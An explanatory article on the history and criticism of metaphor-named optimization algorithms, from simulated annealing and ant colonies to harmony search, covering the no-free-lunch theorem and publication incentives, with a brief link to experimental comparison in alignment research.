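# Metaphor-named algorithms in metaheuristics research and what alignment research can learn from them

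## Metaheuristics and the early analogies that added new ideas, 1960s to 1990s

A metaheuristic is a problem-independent scheme for building search methods that look for good solutions without guaranteeing the best one. Engineers and planners use such methods when a problem has too many possible solutions to check one by one, as in routing vehicles or placing the components of a computer. Several of the best-known metaheuristics began as analogies with natural processes, such as the slow cooling of metal, the evolution of species, and ants finding a short path to food.

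After about 2000, the analogies multiplied. *Beyond metaphors* (Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo, 2026) puts the number of metaphor-named algorithms at more than 500. These are optimization methods described in terms of a natural, social or physical process. The paper argues that many of them are older methods under new names. It does not make this criticism of the early analogies, which introduced operations that can be described without referring to metal or ants.

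Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. They can seldom predict from theory how a change in training will alter a large model's behaviour, so, like metaheuristics researchers, they have to compare methods by experiment. A careless comparison can make an old idea look new or a weak method look strong.

### Exact methods, heuristics and metaheuristics

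A delivery van starts at a depot at kilometre 0 of a straight road, has to visit customers at kilometres −3, 2 and 8, and then returns to the depot. Optimization here means finding the order of visits that minimizes the total distance. The total distance is the objective function, the quantity that an optimizer tries to minimize or maximize. Calculating it for one candidate order is a function evaluation, the usual unit of search effort. If a trip and its reverse count as one, there are three possible round trips. Two are 22 km long and the third is 26 km.

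An exact method guarantees the best answer, and for this van it only has to check all three trips. Mathematicians call the general version the travelling salesman problem, and the number of possible trips grows quickly as stops are added. Twenty stops, including the depot, allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips, and a computer checking a billion a second would need nearly two years to get through them. With 25 stops, it would need about ten million years. *Metaheuristics* (Sörensen, 2013) explains that exact methods can rule out solutions without checking each one. Good methods discard large numbers at a time, but many practical problems are still too hard for them.

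A heuristic is a rule of thumb that doesn't guarantee the best solution, such as "Always drive to the nearest customer not yet visited." Under this rule, the van drives from the depot to kilometre 2, back to −3, out to 8 and home, a trip of 26 km, the longest of the three routes. The rule takes almost no computation, and on many problems people want a decent answer quickly. Another common heuristic starts with a complete solution, tries small changes and keeps any that help. It can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere.

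Fred Glover, an American operations researcher, coined the word "metaheuristic" in 1986. Sörensen and Glover later defined it as a high-level, problem-independent framework that offers guidelines or strategies for developing heuristic algorithms. People also use the word for a specific algorithm built from such a framework. Sörensen compares the framework to a style of cooking and the algorithm to a recipe. A metaheuristic doesn't need an analogy with nature. Glover's own tabu search, for example, keeps a list of recent changes and temporarily forbids the search to repeat them.

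### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies, the oldest of the four methods described here, began with a wind tunnel experiment. In June 1964, students at the Technical University of Berlin were adjusting a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow, where every measurement was noisy. Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, describe the students' procedure as two rules. The students changed all the variables at once, at random and mostly by small amounts. If the device performed no worse, they kept the new settings; otherwise they went back to the old ones. On the plate, this worked better than either adjusting one variable at a time or following an estimated slope. Schwefel, one of those students, and his colleagues later used the approach to design a nozzle for hot water and steam. The resulting shape was so odd that it took a while to understand why it worked.

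The two-rule version has one parent and one offspring, so specialists write it (1+1). In the general notation, μ is the number of parents and λ is the number of offspring per round. A (μ+λ) strategy pools parents and offspring and keeps the best μ. A (μ,λ) strategy discards every parent and keeps the best μ offspring. For example, (5+20) keeps five of 25 solutions, and (5,20) keeps five of 20. In the (μ+1) version, the program combines two randomly chosen parents into one offspring, alters it at random, and drops the worst of the μ+1 solutions.

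Evolution strategies combine random change and selection with a way of learning how large the random changes should be. Beyer and Schwefel complain that opponents mistook the method for blind trial and error. In a 1971 dissertation, Ingo Rechenberg analysed the (1+1) version on two simple mathematical landscapes and found that progress is fastest when roughly one trial in five succeeds. Much smaller steps succeed often but gain little, and much larger ones nearly always fail. Later versions tune the step size during the search by giving each candidate its own step size along with its variables. The program first alters the step size at random, then uses the altered value to change the variables, and finally evaluates the objective. Selection depends only on the objective, but a step size that tends to produce good candidates survives with them.

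This mechanism also explains the comma version, which can discard the best solution found so far. Beyer and Schwefel recall that contemporaries thought this absurd. But when the steps have become too large, nearly all offspring are worse than their parents. Comma selection then keeps the least bad offspring, which tend to be those with smaller steps, so the step size shrinks. This requires a surplus of offspring, at least five per parent if one trial in five succeeds. However, a comma strategy can drift away from the solution altogether, whereas the plus version at worst gets stuck.

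Rechenberg also found that combining parents could substantially speed up the search per generation, though not per function evaluation. How fast a method looks can therefore depend on what the experimenter counts.

Genetic algorithms, which John Holland developed in Michigan over the same period, belong to the same family. They rely more on crossover, which combines parts of two existing solutions into a new one. Sörensen considers several of their components new but notes the drawback of their vocabulary, which calls solutions "chromosomes" and small changes "mutations".

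### Simulated annealing

To get a crystal without defects, a metalworker heats the material and cools it slowly. At high temperature the atoms move freely, and as the material cools they settle into low-energy arrangements. Fast cooling traps them in a poor arrangement, much as a heuristic that accepts only improvements gets trapped in a local optimum. *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi, 1983) turned this process into a search method. It used a rule that Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues had published in 1953 for simulating matter at a fixed temperature, and replaced the energy with the objective function.

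The program makes a small random change to the current solution and calculates how much the objective has risen, Δ. If it has fallen or stayed the same, the program accepts the change. If it has risen, the program accepts the change with probability

exp(−Δ/T)

where T is a number that plays the part of the temperature. After many such steps the program lowers T slightly and carries on, until almost nothing changes any more.

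Suppose a change makes the van's trip 2 km longer. Early in the search, at T = 2, the program accepts the change with probability exp(−2/2), about 0.37, so it can escape a local optimum. Late in the search, at T = 0.5, the probability falls to exp(−2/0.5), about 0.02, and the program behaves almost like a method that accepts only improvements. The new operation was accepting worse solutions with a probability that declines on a schedule.

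Kirkpatrick and colleagues demonstrated simulated annealing on a travelling salesman problem with the cities grouped into nine clusters. At a temperature of T = 1.2, the route inside each cluster was still completely disordered, but the program had already eliminated journeys that crossed more than one gap between clusters. By T = 0.8 the number of long journeys had reached its minimum, and below T = 0.4 their arrangement no longer changed, while the program continued to improve the short ones. The program settled the coarse plan before the details, although it had no explicit instruction to do so. On uniformly scattered cities, up to 6,000 of them, the average step of the annealed route was at most 0.95 in their units, about 15 per cent shorter than the 1.12 produced by always going to the nearest city. However, the nearest-city rule is an easy baseline (an existing method against which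 researchers compare a new one).

The analogy also brought in some mathematics. At a fixed temperature T, if the program is as likely to propose a change as its reverse, a long enough run visits each solution with a probability proportional to exp(−f/T), where f is the solution's objective value. Physicists call this the Gibbs distribution. The National Research Council's *Probability and Algorithms* (1992) describes using it for optimization by sampling at a low temperature, where the result is very likely to be an optimal solution. For the van, the 26 km trip would come up about 6 per cent of the time at T = 2 and about 0.02 per cent at T = 0.5.

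### Ant colony optimization

Ants mark their paths with a chemical, pheromone, and tend to follow paths that other ants have marked. Dorigo, Maniezzo and Colorni (1996), in *The Ant System*, use a small calculation to explain why this favours short routes. Two routes join two points, one twice as long as the other, and 30 ants arrive at each end in every unit of time. At first there is no trail, so 15 take each route. One time unit later, the ants on the short route have crossed it and those on the long route are halfway. New ants at either end therefore find a trail of strength 30 on the short route and 15 on the long one, so 20 of the next 30 take the short route and 10 take the long one. The difference grows until all the ants take the short route.

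In the algorithm, an "ant" is one pass of a procedure that builds a round trip town by town. Standing at town i, it picks the next town j, from those not yet visited, with a probability proportional to

τᵢⱼ^α × (1/dᵢⱼ)^β

where dᵢⱼ is the distance, τᵢⱼ is a stored number called the trail, and α and β set how much each of them counts. If all trails are equal and α = β = 1, an ant at the van's depot goes to the customer 2 km away with probability 0.52, to the one at 3 km with probability 0.35 and to the one at 8 km with probability 0.13. When every ant has finished its trip, the program multiplies all trails by a factor ρ below 1, which makes old information fade. It then adds an amount Q/L to each leg of each trip, where L is the length of the whole trip and Q a constant. With Q at 100, a 22 km trip adds about 4.5 to each of its legs and a 26 km trip about 3.8. Legs that keep turning up in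 short trips gain weight, and later ants choose them more often.

Dorigo and colleagues' new contribution was the table of trail values, a memory shared by all the ants of how well each piece of a solution has done as part of complete solutions. They point out that if α is 0, the trail drops out of the formula and leaves a randomized version of the nearest-town rule that starts from several places. They had no interest in simulating real ants and gave the artificial ones whatever was useful, including knowledge of distances and a list of towns already visited.

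### Particle swarm optimization

*Particle Swarm Optimization* (Kennedy and Eberhart, 1995) describes a program that originally drew a flock of birds on a screen. Kennedy, a social psychologist, and Eberhart, an electrical engineer, wanted to model how members of a group benefit from one another's discoveries. They gave the birds a hidden "cornfield" to look for, saw that the flock found it quickly, and then worked out which parts of the program were responsible.

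The method that emerged handles problems whose solutions are lists of numbers. Each "particle" is one candidate solution with a position x and a velocity v, and it keeps a record p of the best position it has visited. In the form that Poli, Kennedy and Blackwell (2007), in *Particle swarm optimization*, give for the version with an inertia weight, every round updates each particle by two equations:

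v ← ωv + r₁(p − x) + r₂(g − x)

x ← x + v

Here g is the best position found by any particle in the neighbourhood, which may be the whole swarm. The program draws new values of r₁ and r₂, each between 0 and a fixed limit, for every particle and every variable. The inertia weight ω sets how much of the old velocity carries over.

With a single variable, a particle might be at x = 4 and moving at v = −1, with its own best position at 3 and the group's best at 1. If ω = 0.73 and the random draws are 0.5 and 1, the new velocity is −0.73 − 0.5 − 3 = −4.23, and the particle moves to −0.23. It has passed both best positions and will now test a point beyond them. Kennedy and Eberhart credited much of the method's success to this overshooting. Their original version had no ω, which is equivalent to ω = 1, and the upper limit for both random draws was 2. Poli and colleagues note that these settings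 let speeds grow out of control unless the programmer capped them. Later mathematical work by Maurice Clerc led to values that keep the swarm stable, about 0.73 for ω and 1.5 for the limits.

Without the bird analogy, particle swarm optimization moves each candidate solution with momentum and pulls it with random strength towards two remembered points, its own best and its neighbours' best. Kennedy and Eberhart removed much of the analogy themselves through what researchers now call ablation, which means removing one part of a method to see whether that part causes the result. They took out a random disturbance named "craziness", and the search worked as well as before. When they removed the rule that made neighbouring birds match velocities, the search ran slightly faster, though the swarm no longer looked like a flock. Removing the momentum made the search quite ineffective at finding the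 best solution, so they put it back. They concluded that the algorithm "stands without metaphorical support". Their tests were modest, covering a few small neural networks and one difficult function. On that function, the swarm found the best point in every run and needed about as many evaluations as an elementary genetic algorithm.

### Why the analogies earned their place, and what they failed to deliver

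Even severe critics of metaphor-named algorithms make an exception for the early ones. Sörensen grants that simulated annealing, evolutionary algorithms and ant colony optimization added ideas to the field, although they also made its language harder to follow. Camacho-Villalón and his co-authors name the same three. One of those co-authors, Dorigo, invented ant colony optimization and can hardly be neutral about it, but Sörensen has no such stake. Neither list includes particle swarm optimization, but Campelo and Aranha defend it along with other early work in *Lessons from the Evolutionary Computation Bestiary*, as much for how the inventors did their research as for the originality of their methods. They say the inventors used more metaphor than they needed, but tested and refined their methods and compared them with the best available for the same problems. When somebody proposed a theory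 of why a method worked, others took it up or refuted it.

Some of those theories did not hold up well. In 1987 Peter van Laarhoven and Emile Aarts showed that, under fairly simple conditions, simulated annealing finds the optimal solution with probability 1. But this requires unlimited running time, in which checking every solution would also find the best one. According to the building block hypothesis, crossover in genetic algorithms would gather the good parts of different solutions until the whole population shared them. Sörensen says this works only if the problem has such parts and if crossover and mutation do not keep breaking them up.

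The larger hope was for a general-purpose solver, a program that would do well on any problem without any built-in knowledge of it. By Sörensen's account, that hope had also faded by the second half of the 1990s, because a method that exploits the structure of its problem nearly always beats one that ignores it. In the van example, all the customers live on one road, so the driver can go to one end, turn round, go to the other end and come home, serving each customer on the way. This rule gives the shortest trip for any number of customers on any straight road, with no search. An annealing program that is given only the total distance of each trip it tries needs thousands of evaluations to get the same result. Dorigo and colleagues conceded in 1996 that more specialized algorithms could outperform the Ant System in some applications, and that annealing and tabu search had the same problem.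 They thought a general method was useful for problems that differ just enough from the textbook case to rule out the best specialized algorithm.

The early metaheuristics were useful frameworks that still needed a skilled designer, and nothing in their record suggested that another animal metaphor would help. Glover and Manuel Laguna made fun of the idea in their 1997 book on tabu search. They wrote that nature was full of untapped metaphors, such as the beehive, which coordinates diverse tasks, navigates and communicates by several media. It was "perhaps surprising in retrospect", they wrote, that nobody had yet based a new problem-solving method on bees. Somebody may already have done so, since Boussaïd, Lepagnot and Siarry (2013) date the first bee-colony algorithm to 1993. The bee algorithms that Sörensen lists begin with one by Sunil Nakrani and Craig Tovey in 2004, followed by Derviş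 Karaboga's artificial bee colony in 2005 and an algorithm modelled on the mating of honey bees in 2006.

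## How metaphor-named algorithms multiplied after 2000, and why

The bee algorithms of 2004 to 2006 were among many metaphor-named methods. By 2013, Sörensen could list others based on jumping frogs, refracted light, spiral galaxies, colonizing empires and sperm cells moving toward an egg. The insects used as metaphors included ants, bees, flies, fruit flies, termites, fireflies and glow worms.

### Counting the algorithms

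In 2014 a paper on "Cat Swarm Optimisation" prompted Felipe Campelo and Claus Aranha to start the Evolutionary Computation Bestiary, a humorous online catalogue of metaphor-named methods. They later used it to chart how many new methods appeared each year. Between 2000 and 2008, researchers published a few a year, including algorithms based on sheep flocks, parliamentary elections and the Big Bang. The average rose to over one a month between 2009 and 2013, and to two a month after 2014, including four algorithms based on whales and three based on football. By late 2021 the Bestiary had over 260 entries, and dozens more methods, including ones based on gorilla troops and Mexican axolotls, were waiting to be checked. The chart shows a dip in 2020, which Campelo and Aranha attribute to delays in finding and recording new papers.

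Other researchers catalogued the algorithms for their own purposes. *Comprehensive Taxonomies of Nature- and Bio-inspired Optimization* (Molina, Poyatos and colleagues, 2020) classifies the literature both by source of inspiration and by how each algorithm generates new solutions. *Performance assessment and exhaustive listing of 500+ nature inspired metaheuristic algorithms* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a list to accompany a performance test. *A survey on pioneering metaheuristic algorithms between 2019 and 2024* (Dokeroglu, Canturk and Kucukyilmaz, 2025) aims to identify the most influential recent methods and also reports a count that Rajwar and colleagues made in 2023.

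| Catalogue | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Molina and colleagues, 2020 | more than 300 | nature-inspired methods since the late 1980s |
| Bestiary, late 2021 | over 260 | metaphor-named methods in peer-reviewed publications |
| Ma and colleagues, 2022 | more than 500 | metaheuristics of all kinds |
| Rajwar and colleagues, 2023 | about 540 | metaheuristics of all kinds |
| Dokeroglu and colleagues, 2025 | more than 500 | new metaheuristics of the past three decades |

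The totals differ mainly because the compilers counted different things. *EC Bestiary* (Campelo and Aranha, 2018) lists only algorithms from the peer-reviewed literature and relies partly on volunteers to submit entries. Molina and colleagues considered an algorithm's influence, including its citations and the variants it had inspired, so obscure methods were less likely to be included. The larger lists cover metaheuristics in general, including some with no metaphor in their names, such as the "gradient-based optimizer" listed by Dokeroglu and colleagues. The totals also depend on whether a compiler counts a variant as a separate algorithm. *Nature-Inspired Algorithms in Optimization* (2024) still gave only "more than 200" algorithms and variants, from a survey it called incomplete.

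None of these totals is a count of bad algorithms. Oskay points out in *When Optimization Meets Clickbait* that the Bestiary lists sound classics next to the zombies. The figure "more than 500" is also no more certain for being repeated often. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues used it in 2026, citing the Bestiary and the list by Ma and colleagues.

Camacho-Villalón and colleagues also write that the number has grown steadily since critics published an open letter against such papers. They give no yearly figures, but the survey by Dokeroglu and colleagues provides a rough check. It examined 158 metaheuristics introduced from 2019 to 2024, or 2.2 a month, close to the Bestiary's rate after 2014. The actual rate was higher, because the survey left out many others from those years. So inventors kept up their pace at least until 2024, though these numbers don't show that they sped up.

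### The standard paper

Most of the papers follow the same pattern, starting with a striking behaviour. A typical case is the antlion optimizer of 2015, which is based on how an antlion digs a cone-shaped pit in the sand, hides at the bottom and waits for an ant to fall in. Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022), in *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*, complain that such papers dwell on how many species there are and how remarkable they are, but often fail to explain what the animals are supposed to be optimizing. In the ant algorithms of the 1990s, it was the length of the route, but Camacho-Villalón and his co-authors could not find anything that the antlion optimizes.

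The inventor then draws a loose analogy. In the antlion optimizer, each stored solution is an antlion. Better solutions have bigger pits, which give them a better chance of influencing the next solutions. A new solution is an ant, whose position is the average of two random walks, one around a chosen antlion and one around the best antlion found so far. This averaging has no obvious connection to an ant in a pit. The analogy in the bat algorithm of 2010 is even looser. It assumes that bats can tell prey from obstacles "in some magical way" and that their calls can only become quieter, and it moves every bat towards the best-placed one.

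The next step is a new vocabulary. Harmony search, published in 2001, takes its terms from jazz musicians playing together. A solution is a "harmony", each of its variables is a "note", the stored set of solutions is the "harmony memory", and a solution with a better objective value "sounds better". According to *Mitigating Metaphors* (2019), even readers with a background in metaheuristics can need considerable time to work out what such an algorithm does. The vocabulary also makes algorithms harder to compare. Campelo and Aranha give the example of a bird throwing a cuckoo's egg out of its nest and a bee scouting for food. In the code, both mean that the search has stalled and the computer generates a new random solution.

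The inventor then compares the new algorithm with others, typically old or poorly tuned ones, on easy problems. Some papers compare mammal algorithms only with other mammal algorithms. Finally, the inventor claims that the new method beats earlier ones, as Sörensen reports inventors always do.

Papers that introduce a new biological analogy don't have to be written this way. *Loop-Extrusion Linkage* (2026) names its method after the way cells fold their DNA, but it presents the work as a study of one mechanism and tests the method with parts removed. It reports that the full method won on three of six test functions with 10,000 function evaluations, but that simpler versions and established baselines usually did better with 50,000.

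Inventors also have to explain why another algorithm is needed. Camacho-Villalón and his co-authors found that some simply note that nobody has used the metaphor before. Many others appeal to a mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems for optimization in 1997. Their best-known result concerns a finite set X of candidate solutions and a finite set Y of possible objective values. An objective function assigns one value to each candidate, so there are |Y|^|X| possible functions. The theorem compares search methods that know nothing about the function except the values they have already calculated, and it counts only evaluations of candidates that a method has not tried before. If f is the function, a the method and d a particular sequence of m values found by m evaluations, then the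 sum over all functions

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a)

is the same for every method a. In other words, if every possible function is equally likely, all methods find good values equally often. This includes methods that choose each new candidate in the light of earlier results, and it includes picking candidates at random.

The smallest interesting case has two candidates, A and B, and two possible values, 0 and 1, of which 0 is better. There are four functions:

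| Function | Value at A | Value at B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

A method that evaluates A first finds a 0 on its first evaluation for functions 1 and 2, and a method that evaluates B first does so for functions 1 and 3. Each succeeds on two of the four functions, and a method that chooses between A and B at random does equally well on average. After two evaluations, every method has evaluated both A and B and has found a 0 on three of the four functions. No other options exist here, so no new method can achieve a better average.

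The tie depends on weighting all four functions equally. If an engineer knows that A is never worse than B, that rules out function 3. Starting with A then finds a 0 immediately in two of the three remaining cases, and starting with B does so in only one, so a little knowledge of the problem makes one method better than the other.

Practical problems nearly always have some structure of this kind. If a delivery van swaps two neighbouring stops on a long round trip, most of the route stays the same, so the new distance is usually close to the old one. A search can exploit this by making small changes to good routes. Most of the functions the theorem averages over lack this structure, so the value of one solution doesn't help predict the value of a similar one.

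### What inventors conclude from the theorem

Seyedali Mirjalili and colleagues wrote in their 2014 paper on the grey wolf optimizer that the no free lunch theorem makes the field highly active and that this motivated their attempt. In the antlion paper, Mirjalili wrote that the theorem "allows researchers to propose new algorithms". A 2021 paper introducing an algorithm based on Ali Baba and the forty thieves also cited the theorem as encouragement and said that "the door is still open".

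The argument is right that, since no method is best on every possible problem, a new one might be the best on some of them. But an inventor who relies on this has to say which problems those are and why the method suits them, which the theorem can't show. Under the theorem's assumptions, neither the grey wolf optimizer nor any successor does better on average than random guessing. The theorem also undermines the last step of the standard paper, because if all functions were equally likely, a victory on twenty test functions would be no evidence of performance on the next one. Inventors who generalize from their test results are assuming that practical problems share some structure with the tests, and under that assumption the theorem no longer applies.

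Camacho-Villalón and his co-authors make a more technical objection, citing work by Anne Auger and Olivier Teytaud, that the theorem fails in continuous domains, where the variables can take any value in a range. It also fails for problems with several objectives. Most metaphor-named algorithms are for continuous problems, including those in the three papers quoted here. An inventor could answer that a computer stores only finitely many numbers, so every search space is finite in practice. Even if that is right, the theorem still assumes that every function is equally likely, and anyone who sells an optimizer to engineers must reject that assumption.

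### Publications and citations as rewards

Inventors can cite the theorem in their introductions, but it doesn't explain why so many people wanted to write these papers. Critics mostly blame the pressure to publish. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues (2026) write that this pressure drives the trend more than scientific discovery does. Campelo and Aranha think that researchers see a metaphor-named algorithm as an easy, safe publication with a potentially high reward. *A Brief Review of Nature-Inspired Algorithms for Optimization*, a 2013 survey of the methods, had already remarked that some researchers "artificially invent new algorithms for the sake of publications".

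These critics know the field well, but none of them supports this judgement with a survey of inventors or a comparison of departments with strong and weak publication targets. The pressure to publish is also common to most of academic science, and most fields have no equivalent of the Bestiary, so conditions specific to optimization must also contribute, above all how easy it is to invent a new algorithm. Sörensen notes that optimization is perhaps the only field in which a process unrelated to the subject can inspire a new method. Inventors have many animals to choose from, and they can run the standard test functions without a laboratory.

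The citations are easier to document. On 6 June 2022, Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle looked up the six algorithms they had analysed on Google Scholar:

| Algorithm | Year | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Grey wolf optimizer | 2014 | 8,468 |
| Whale optimization algorithm | 2016 | 5,407 |
| Bat algorithm | 2010 | 5,201 |
| Firefly algorithm | 2009 | 4,317 |
| Moth-flame algorithm | 2015 | 2,376 |
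| Antlion optimizer | 2015 | 2,096 |

Together they had almost 28,000 citations. Newer algorithms have been cited as heavily. Harris hawks optimization, which appeared in 2019, had 11,300 citations by November 2024, according to Dokeroglu and colleagues. The 23 algorithms they consider most influential had about 69,000 in total.

But both groups of researchers chose these algorithms partly because they had been cited so often, and most inventors' algorithms are cited much less. Sörensen observes that most of the insect algorithms had only a small effect on the literature. Researchers also cite algorithms in order to criticize them or compare them with their own. Since papers introducing metaphor-named algorithms often compare them only with older ones of the same kind, each new paper adds to the older algorithms' citation counts, whether or not anyone besides the inventors of such algorithms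 finds them useful.

An automatic search of publication records by Campelo and Aranha found that the six most prolific inventors in the Bestiary each created between six and ten methods, and that at least 40 people created two or more. Campelo and Aranha believe that such careers encourage imitators. They also cite a 2021 analysis by Alexandros Tzanetos and Georgios Dounias, who looked at clusters of metaphors from the same research groups and raised the possibility that some groups were splitting one piece of work into several papers. Still, the six most prolific inventors account for at most 60 of the roughly 260 entries, so most of the list comes from other people.

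Inventors also advertise their algorithms. Sörensen noticed that a single researcher often promotes a method vigorously and co-writes a large share of all the papers about it. Some methods had their own social media profiles, and the profile for the intelligent water drops algorithm "liked" the galaxy-based search algorithm. In *Sharks, Zombies and Volleyball*, an earlier version of their article, Campelo and Aranha report that inventors often write to ask for a place in the Bestiary, although its mockery is hard to miss. The two editors have never worked out whether these inventors misunderstand the tone or expect to benefit from the exposure anyway.

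### How poor methods can spread without bad intentions

Campelo and Aranha cite *The natural selection of bad science* (2016) to explain how incentives could lower the standards of a whole field. In it, Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath simulate competing laboratories that test hypotheses, most of which are false. Putting more effort into each test reduces false positives but takes more time, so careful laboratories complete fewer studies. The laboratories earn credit for publications, and positive results are easier to publish.

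In the simulation, when an old laboratory closes, a new one copies the methods of a laboratory that has earned a lot of credit, with small random changes. Over many rounds, effort falls and the share of false findings rises, even though no laboratory cheats or plans to cut corners. Smaldino and McElreath also let laboratories repeat one another's studies, but this only slowed the decline.

The simulation selects laboratories for publication credit. Careless habits spread because they produce many publications and survive with the laboratories that have them, much as good step sizes spread in an evolution strategy.

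Smaldino and McElreath had in mind sciences that test whether an effect exists, whereas a metaheuristics paper usually reports which of several programs scored best. The nearest equivalent of a false positive is a win over a badly tuned competing algorithm. With that substitution, the model fits what critics describe, including the way one type of paper spread through the field. The model shows that rewards for publication are enough to produce such a result. To show that they did so in metaheuristics, someone would have to find out whether researchers with careless experiments published more, got better posts and trained more students. The critics' evidence on prolific inventors covers only how much they published, and only for a few people.

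### Journals far from the subject

Campelo and Aranha found that the algorithms in the Bestiary had first appeared in some journals on optimization and computational intelligence, but in more journals on applications, especially in engineering. They see two reasons for this. Engineers who need an optimizer can't easily judge between hundreds of strangely named algorithms, so they often pick one they have seen frequently. And inventors who have trouble publishing in a specialist journal may turn to one whose reviewers know less about optimization.

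Campelo and Aranha's most extreme example is a "COVID-19 optimisation algorithm" published in a biomedical informatics journal. They summarize its abstract as arguing that the disease was overloading hospitals and had to be contained, so the world needed an efficient optimizer. The algorithm didn't address any medical problem. They conclude that the reviewers probably lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong with the paper.

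Sörensen saw the consequences when he and Annelies De Corte reviewed methods for designing water distribution networks, including frog leaping and a combination of particle swarms with harmony search. The most complicated method took almost seven pages to explain, but none could beat a simple rule that fitted into one paragraph.

The list of journals doesn't show why the inventors published there. Some may have been avoiding expert reviewers. Others may be engineers who published where engineers normally publish and happened to get reviewers without that expertise. The reason hardly matters for explaining how the algorithms spread, but it matters a good deal for judging the inventors.

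### The up-the-wall game

Specialist journals published metaphor-named algorithms too, and Sörensen thinks the field's own idea of success was partly responsible. He borrows a phrase from Edmund Burke and colleagues, who in 2009 called this kind of research an "up-the-wall game". The game has no rules, and the only aim is to get higher up the wall than the others, here by scoring better on the standard test problems. A paper that explains why a method works but doesn't set a record has little chance of being published. Sörensen asks how many of his colleagues have submitted such an analysis, only to receive a short review demanding results as good as the best known.

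Researchers do better at this game if they adjust an algorithm until it does well on the standard problems, even if those have little in common with real ones. Sörensen says it was not uncommon to adjust the settings separately for each test problem. Some researchers even "tuned" the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Each seed produces different choices, so they were in effect repeating the experiment and keeping the luckiest result.

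Competing on scores favors inventors of new algorithms. Someone improving an old method has to beat results that experts have been raising for years, while someone introducing a new name can choose which algorithms to compare against. Reviewers who look only at the scores won't ask whether the algorithm contains anything new. Sörensen bases this account on his long experience as an author and reader in the field. Nobody has counted how many explanatory papers the journals rejected, so the strength of this effect compared with the pressure to publish is unknown.

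### Innocent explanations

Ignorance of earlier work explains at least part of the growth. In 2010 Dennis Weyland showed that harmony search was a special case of the (μ+1) evolution strategy, which Rechenberg had described almost 30 years before harmony search appeared. Zong Woo Geem, the inventor of harmony search, replied that he had looked on Wikipedia and not found the (μ+1) structure there. Sörensen treats the reply as an unintended confession that Geem didn't know the literature on evolution strategies. The reply doesn't show that harmony search was new, but it is evidence that Geem didn't knowingly copy the older method.

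The vocabulary helps keep people unaware of earlier work. An engineer who thinks in terms of notes and harmonies will not search for "recombination" or "mutation", and a newcomer who learns about optimization from papers on wolves may not discover that an older literature exists. This may also be why criticism had so little effect. Google Scholar found just over 500 results for "harmony search" when Weyland did his analysis in 2010, and almost 3,000 two years later. Sörensen suspects that Geem's promotion of the method contributed a lot to this growth. But many of the new users were probably applying it to problems in their own fields and had never come across Weyland's paper.

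Others say, more favourably, that new algorithms appeared because the old ones had real defects. Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *A Review on Influx of Bio-Inspired Algorithms*, say that genetic algorithms and particle swarms often settled too early on a mediocre solution and needed careful tuning by hand. They see the grey wolf and whale algorithms as a response to these problems. Dokeroglu and colleagues likewise see the steady supply of new methods as a sign that practical problems continue to require them.

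The defects were real, and specialists had been working on them for years, but this only explains why somebody would modify a particle swarm, not why they would give the result a new name and vocabulary. The favourable account also suggests that the newer algorithms should perform better, but when Ma and colleagues tested eleven of them, ten performed worse than improved versions of older methods from 2017. Inventors may well have intended to fix the defects and believed that they had succeeded, especially if they only compared their work with weak algorithms.

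Some critics also claim to know what the inventors intended. Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle write that the only purpose of the bat metaphor was evidently to conceal that the algorithm was unnecessary. Comparing equations, as they do, can show that two methods have the same parts. It can't show whether the inventor sincerely believed in the metaphor, because the equations would be the same either way.

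Camacho-Villalón and colleagues also describe a case in which good faith is easy to see. In 2008 Dan Simon published biogeography-based optimization, inspired by how species spread between islands. Three years later, Simon and colleagues set the metaphor aside, compared the algorithm's operations one by one with those of earlier methods, and reported that it was a generalization of a genetic algorithm with a form of recombination from the 1960s. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues accept that an inventor can start from a serious scientific analogy, translate it properly into an algorithm and still end up with something that already exists.

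## Old methods under new names: the analyses of 2010 to 2026

Simon and colleagues compared their own algorithm with older methods, but critics have had to make that comparison for most other metaphor-named algorithms. They use component-based analysis, rewriting a method in standard terms and matching each part to earlier methods. Dennis Weyland's 2010 analysis of harmony search was one of the first. It started an argument, still going on in 2026, about how alike two methods must be to count as the same.

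### Harmony search without the music

Without its musical terms, harmony search works like this:

1. The program fills its memory with random solutions and evaluates the objective function for each.
2. It builds a new solution one variable at a time, usually by copying the variable's value from a randomly chosen stored solution.
3. It sometimes shifts a copied value slightly ("pitch adjustment").
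4. For some variables it ignores the memory and picks a random value from the whole permitted range.
5. It evaluates the new solution. If this beats the worst solution in the memory, it takes that solution's place. The program then returns to step 2.

Suppose we want to minimize x² + y², and the memory holds (1, 8), (3, 5) and (6, 2), with values of 65, 34 and 40. The program might copy x = 1 from the first solution and y = 2 from the third, then shift y to 2.5. The new solution, (1, 2.5), has a value of 7.25, so it replaces (1, 8), the worst of the three. Nothing in this procedure depends on music. As Sörensen remarks, musicians don't draw notes from a uniform random distribution, and the harmony memory has no equivalent in real life.

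Weyland (2010), in *A Rigorous Analysis of the Harmony Search Algorithm*, argued that harmony search is a special case of a (μ+1) evolution strategy, which adds one offspring per round and then drops the worst solution. The three stored solutions in the example are the parents. Copying values from different parents is recombination, and the small shifts and completely random values are mutation. Harmony search replaces the worst stored solution if the new one is better, which leaves the same survivors as pooling all four and dropping the worst.

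Weyland (2015), in *A critical analysis of the harmony search algorithm*, followed this up with a formal proof and concluded that harmony search offers nothing new except its terminology, and that the best harmony search can never outperform the best evolution strategy. The second conclusion follows from the first, because every harmony search is then also an evolution strategy. But it doesn't help an engineer choose between two particular programs, because a well-tuned harmony search can easily outperform a badly tuned evolution strategy.

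### Geem's reply

Zong Woo Geem replied in *Survival of the Fittest Algorithm or the Novelest Algorithm?* that the two methods differ and that an algorithm survives because of its performance, whether or not it is novel. Sörensen found the reply "less than fully convincing", and people remember it mainly for the remark about Wikipedia, but Geem also made arguments that deserve an answer.

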